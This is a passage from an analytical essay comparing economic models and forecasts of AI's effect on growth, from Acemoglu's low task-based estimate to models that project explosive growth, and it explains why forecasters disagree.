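The first three inputs hold AI's abilities close to their 2023 level, when researchers estimated the 20%. The calculation counts only savings on existing tasks, so it excludes faster research. Acemoglu left research out because he did not expect AI to transform science within ten years. He also states that the result holds so long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper.

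Changing the inputs shows how much depends on them, and how much depends on the formula:

| | Acemoglu's draft | Higher inputs | AI helps with every task | AI does every task for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of those where it pays | 23% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| Gain after ten years | 0.71% | 6.8% | 15% | 57% |
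| Added growth, points a year | 0.07 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

Even free labour for every task in the economy would add only 4.6 points a year. The formula has no term for building more AI workers or for the new ideas they might have, so no inputs can make it produce explosive growth, just as none could make the physicists' exchange economies grow. The estimate may still be right for the small change Acemoglu had in mind, but it cannot be evidence against explosive growth after full automation, because the formula rules out such growth from the start.

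So far, Acemoglu's inputs have held up fairly well. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI contributed to 1.4% of American work in mid-2026, about two years into the ten-year period. Steady growth towards Acemoglu's 4.6% would have reached about 1% by then. They assume that AI makes this work about 40% more productive, which is a labour saving of 29%, close to Acemoglu's 27%. So the dispute is mostly about the remaining eight years. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, people do 12% of all work with AI by 2030.

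Acemoglu's view of AI has shifted somewhat. According to Fortune (2026), he finds much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", but recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (republished by Gans, 2026), he calls current models' capabilities impressive but suspects that laboratories are building "distorted intelligence", which pursues goals on its own without the general, well-adapted judgment that we usually mean by intelligence. If he is right, tasks that depend on context will stay difficult for AI, and the low estimate of savings will be easier to defend.

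Other researchers have found much larger effects using the same framework. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate, which it gives as 0.06 points a year, with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points, calculated from data on how people use Claude. Anthropic's estimate is 12 to 30 times as high. Neither estimate includes gains from faster research.

Holding AI's abilities fixed becomes harder to defend over longer periods. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) adapted Acemoglu's method to Europe but looked only five years ahead, because the method does not capture long-term transformation. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, looks much further ahead. It predicts that AI will make American GDP 1.5% larger than it would otherwise be in 2035, almost 3% larger in 2055 and 3.7% larger in 2075. In the last twenty years of that forecast,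 AI adds only about 0.04 percentage points a year to growth. The group assumes that cost savings rise from 25% to 40%, but it leaves out new products, better quality and new kinds of work, and advises considerable caution about its estimates.

### Coey's objections to standard growth models

Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model includes research, the largest omission from Acemoglu's. Coey objects that it contains little that is specific to AI. It puts all ideas in a single stock, whether they concern cancer drugs or training language models. New ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more research. But in an AI laboratory, a better algorithm can speed up the next experiment long before it affects GDP. A model with one stock of ideas cannot represent this loop, whereas Davidson and colleagues' model can because it treats software, chips and other technology separately.

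Coey also suggests adding digital workers, so that the output of each task becomes

a · machines + b · people + c · digital workers

where a, b and c measure how productive each is at the task. Investment in AI increases the number of digital workers, and wear and tear reduces it. Suppose that 100 people do a bottleneck task alongside one digital worker who is as good as they are. If the number of digital workers doubles every year, they outnumber the people after seven years, and a few years later the task's output is nearly doubling every year too.

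However, the machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can also replace people and accumulate through investment. Adding digital workers changes the model's forecast only if they can do tasks that its machines cannot yet do at a competitive price. The proposal therefore partly amounts to assuming that automation will speed up.

Coey also suggests that AI could make people better at the tasks they keep, which would matter even if they kept some tasks forever. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a machine or a person does each task, and better machines do not help people improve at theirs. When people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If AI helped workers such as nurses and electricians improve by 3% a year instead, growth would eventually settle near 3%.

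### Why old parameters can fail

Jones and Tonetti took their parameters from data on past decades, and Coey doubts that all of them would stay the same if the rest of the economy changed. The rate at which firms automated the remaining human tasks, 1.7% a year, comes from a period when almost every task needed its own machine. A robot that paints cars, for example, cannot do the accounts. If one AI system can learn both jobs, automating the second costs much less, and the old rate no longer applies.

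The data already contain a hint that this rate is not structural, since the computer industry automated its remaining tasks at 4.2% a year.

Coey raises the same doubt about the idea equation. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the estimate for the American economy, technology grows 1.3% a year when research effort grows 4% a year. If AI helped scientists find and combine earlier results, β might fall to 2, and the same growth in research effort would make technology grow 2% a year. AI might also raise λ by directing research better. Coey acknowledges that the evidence for such changes is still anecdotal.

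Changes of this kind can also slow growth. Around 1960, forecasters calculated that world population would become infinite in 2026. Their model fitted past growth well, but birth rates then fell. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that forecasts of explosive growth also apply growth models outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Because old parameters may fail, every forecast deserves less confidence, but this alone does not favour a higher one.

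### Do the objections have numbers?

Erdil and Besiroglu argued in 2023 that many arguments against explosive growth were too vague to test. For example, a critic might say that land or energy will run short without calculating how much growth the shortage would still allow. They do this calculation for slow automation. If automation eventually raised output 10,000-fold but took 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. They accept that automation this slow would prevent explosive growth, but consider any delay longer than about 40 years implausible.

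Erdil and Besiroglu rated five of nine objections "unlikely" to block explosive growth and four "very unlikely", yet put the overall chance of explosive growth, given AI that can do nearly all work, at only about even. These judgments can be consistent, because the chances of individually unlikely objections add up. If "unlikely" meant 10%, "very unlikely" meant 3%, and the objections were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 48%. Erdil and Besiroglu, however, expect the objections to overlap.

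Researchers have since put numbers on many of the objections:

| Objection | Who estimated it | Result | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep many tasks | Jones and Tonetti | Firms automated 1.7% of them a year | The rate with current AI |
| Experiments need chips | Whitfill and Wu | Elasticity of 2.58 or −0.10 | Which figure is right |
| Factories take time to build | Binder | An automated economy doubles in one to three years | When robots will be good enough |
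| Workers and investors hold back | Potlogea and Ho | 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks | How strong these frictions really are |
| Firms adopt AI slowly | Korinek and colleagues | 2.4% to 15.4% growth in 2030 | Whether firms can absorb faster change |
| Regulation | IMF | Over 30% off Europe's gains | How long the rules would last |
| People prefer human services | Imas and colleagues | Higher bids for an artist's unique print | The share of all spending affected |
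| Some research must happen in order | Trammell | An equation without measurements | How many AI researchers can work at once |
| Firms cannot trust AI | Erdil and Besiroglu | An assumed 25% of tasks stay with people | Any measured share |
| AI companies have market power | Nobody | None | Everything |

The complaint was fairer in 2023 than it is now, but some numbers in the table rest on assumptions rather than measurements. The IMF's figure, as Cunningham reports it, comes from assuming that AI is only half as useful in the tasks, jobs and industries that regulation affects. It also applies to a gain of about 1% over five years, so the loss is roughly 0.3% of output. The figure is a poor guide to how regulation would affect an economy that could otherwise grow by 30% a year.

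Erdil and Besiroglu draw different conclusions from the same two numbers. An AI that sometimes invents legal references needs a person to check its work, and they suppose that such checks could keep 25% of tasks with people. With an elasticity of substitution of one-third, they find it quite plausible that this would block explosive growth. Yet when they discuss people's preference for human services, they use the same share and elasticity and conclude that output would still rise about tenfold, enough for explosive growth if it happened within a decade. Both conclusions can be true because the two numbers determine only how far output rises. Whether growth is explosive also depends on how fast output rises, which has to be estimated separately.

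Market power is the clearest gap. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that *GATE* leaves it out and may therefore exaggerate how quickly the digital workforce grows. Suppose a company can supply AI labour for $1 an hour, while human labour costs $30. Without competitors, the company might charge $25, and firms would automate far less work than they would at $1. The size of this effect depends on whether competitors can offer equally good AI.

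In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Leam (2026) raises an objection to both sceptical and optimistic models. Almost all economic studies of AI examine how much AI could increase output, but few examine what people would want the extra output for. If AI mostly makes more of what people already have enough of, the optimistic models overstate growth. If it provides something new that people badly want, Acemoglu's calculation leaves out the main benefit, because it counts only savings on existing tasks.

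### Mechanisms that nobody can measure yet

An unquantified objection can still be correct. A sceptic in 1960 could have predicted that something would stop population growth from accelerating, without knowing that birth rates would fall or by how much. Leaving that mechanism out of the equations amounted to assuming it would have no effect, which turned out to be much less accurate than a vague guess would have been.

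Erdil and Besiroglu offer a way to put a number on unknown obstacles. Since the beginning of agriculture, economic growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, before population stopped keeping pace. That is one obstacle in one and a half orders of magnitude. A standard formula for estimating the chance of rare events then gives a probability of

1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

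that another obstacle appears before growth speeds up by a further factor of ten. They lower this figure after looking at land, energy and capital individually, none of which seems likely to run short soon enough. But the method was meant to cover obstacles that nobody has thought of, and checking the familiar ones says little about those. On the other hand, an estimate based on a single past obstacle is very uncertain.

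Unknown mechanisms could also speed growth up. In 1900, nobody could have measured what computers would do for research. A critic who relies on unmeasured obstacles therefore needs a reason to think obstacles are more common than accelerators. The long period of steady growth in rich countries is one such reason, although it occurred when machines could not replace people in most work.

### Fourteen forecasts

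Cunningham's compilation contains 14 forecasts from 2023 to 2025 and gives the main assumptions behind most of them. The forecasts include estimates from Goldman Sachs, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's alternative to Acemoglu's estimate, and forecasts from two papers Anton Korinek co-wrote, one with Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson and the other with Donghyun Suh.

| Forecast | Added growth, points a year | Main assumption |
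|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | AI eventually affects about 15% of GDP |
| IMF, for Europe | 0.2 | Acemoglu's method over five years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | Acemoglu's method with other inputs, or a repeat of electricity or computers |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | AI replaces up to a quarter of current work, without robots |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | Cognitive workers become 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
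| Korinek and Suh | 18 | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| *GATE* | 30 | More computing eventually automates all work |

Of the 14 forecasts, 12 are below three percentage points a year. The other two are the only ones in which AI eventually does all work. The figures are only roughly comparable because some are for GDP and others for productivity, and they cover different periods and countries.

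The agreement among the 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasters at the IMF and the European Central Bank used Acemoglu's framework, and Penn Wharton used the same estimate as Acemoglu, that 23% of suitable tasks are worth automating. The Bank for International Settlements assumed, rather than estimated, that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs and the paper by Baily and colleagues. It then calculated the effects on the rest of the economy.

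Some economists are linked to both low and high figures. Korinek's name is on estimates of both 2.8 and 18 points. Aghion expects about one extra point of growth over the next decade, but he also helped write the paper showing how automated research could make output infinite. These views are compatible because the lower figures are for AI as a useful tool over about ten years, and the higher ones are for an economy that no longer needs workers.

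A model's result may also differ from what its authors believe. Ege Erdil, the lead author of *GATE*, does not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Some of the highest forecasts are informal. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people in a tweet to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

### When the two sides talk to each other

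Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes two attempts to bring such views closer together. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants estimated, among other things, the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. They read each other's arguments and could earn rewards for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers.

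| | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 5% | 2.5% |
| Median AI expert | 25% | 25% |

The institute then made a more intensive attempt with 22 recruits who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments in a way the other side accepted. Their forecasts did not converge either.

The sceptic in *The Great Inflection?* (Asterisk, 2023) concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people keep the beliefs they started with. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, most of it unrelated to AI.

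Probability theory supports part of this explanation. Suppose both groups see evidence that is three times as likely if growth will exceed 15% as if it will not. The superforecasters should move from 5% to 14% and the AI experts from 25% to 50%, so the gap in percentage points grows even though both groups interpret the evidence correctly. If the evidence is instead a hundred times as likely, they should reach 84% and 97%, so only strong evidence brings their forecasts close together.

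But different starting beliefs alone would not explain why the superforecasters halved their forecast while the AI experts kept theirs. The superforecasters apparently took the discussion as evidence against rapid growth, and the AI experts did not. The two groups therefore also disagreed about how strong the arguments were, unless the superforecasters were mainly moving towards each other's forecasts. The tournament is an imperfect guide to economists' views, since superforecasters come from many professions.

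The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030. The median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year, and experts expected only around 4% if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Convincing the economists that such progress was certain would therefore not have closed most of the gap between their forecasts and explosive growth. Clancy and Besiroglu likewise still disagreed in their debate after assuming that AI would do most human work.

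AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more optimistic than Asterisk and traces the gap to specific assumptions whose predictions people can already test. The two explanations are compatible. Changing the inputs to Acemoglu's formula raises the result from less than a tenth of a point to almost two points a year, but reaching 18 or 30 points requires a different formula, so the choice of model explains most of the numerical gap. Starting beliefs matter because they influence which model an economist considers worth using. For example, an economist who expects AI to resemble earlier software has little reason to use a model in which companies can manufacture workers.

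Moderately faster growth might not change many minds. Leam notes that American growth reached around 5% a year in the late 1990s, when the spread of broadband added about one point. A sceptic could see another such boom as ordinary technological progress. Several years of growth above 10% in the United States would be much harder to explain that way, because no large economy has sustained such growth while already using the world's most advanced technology.
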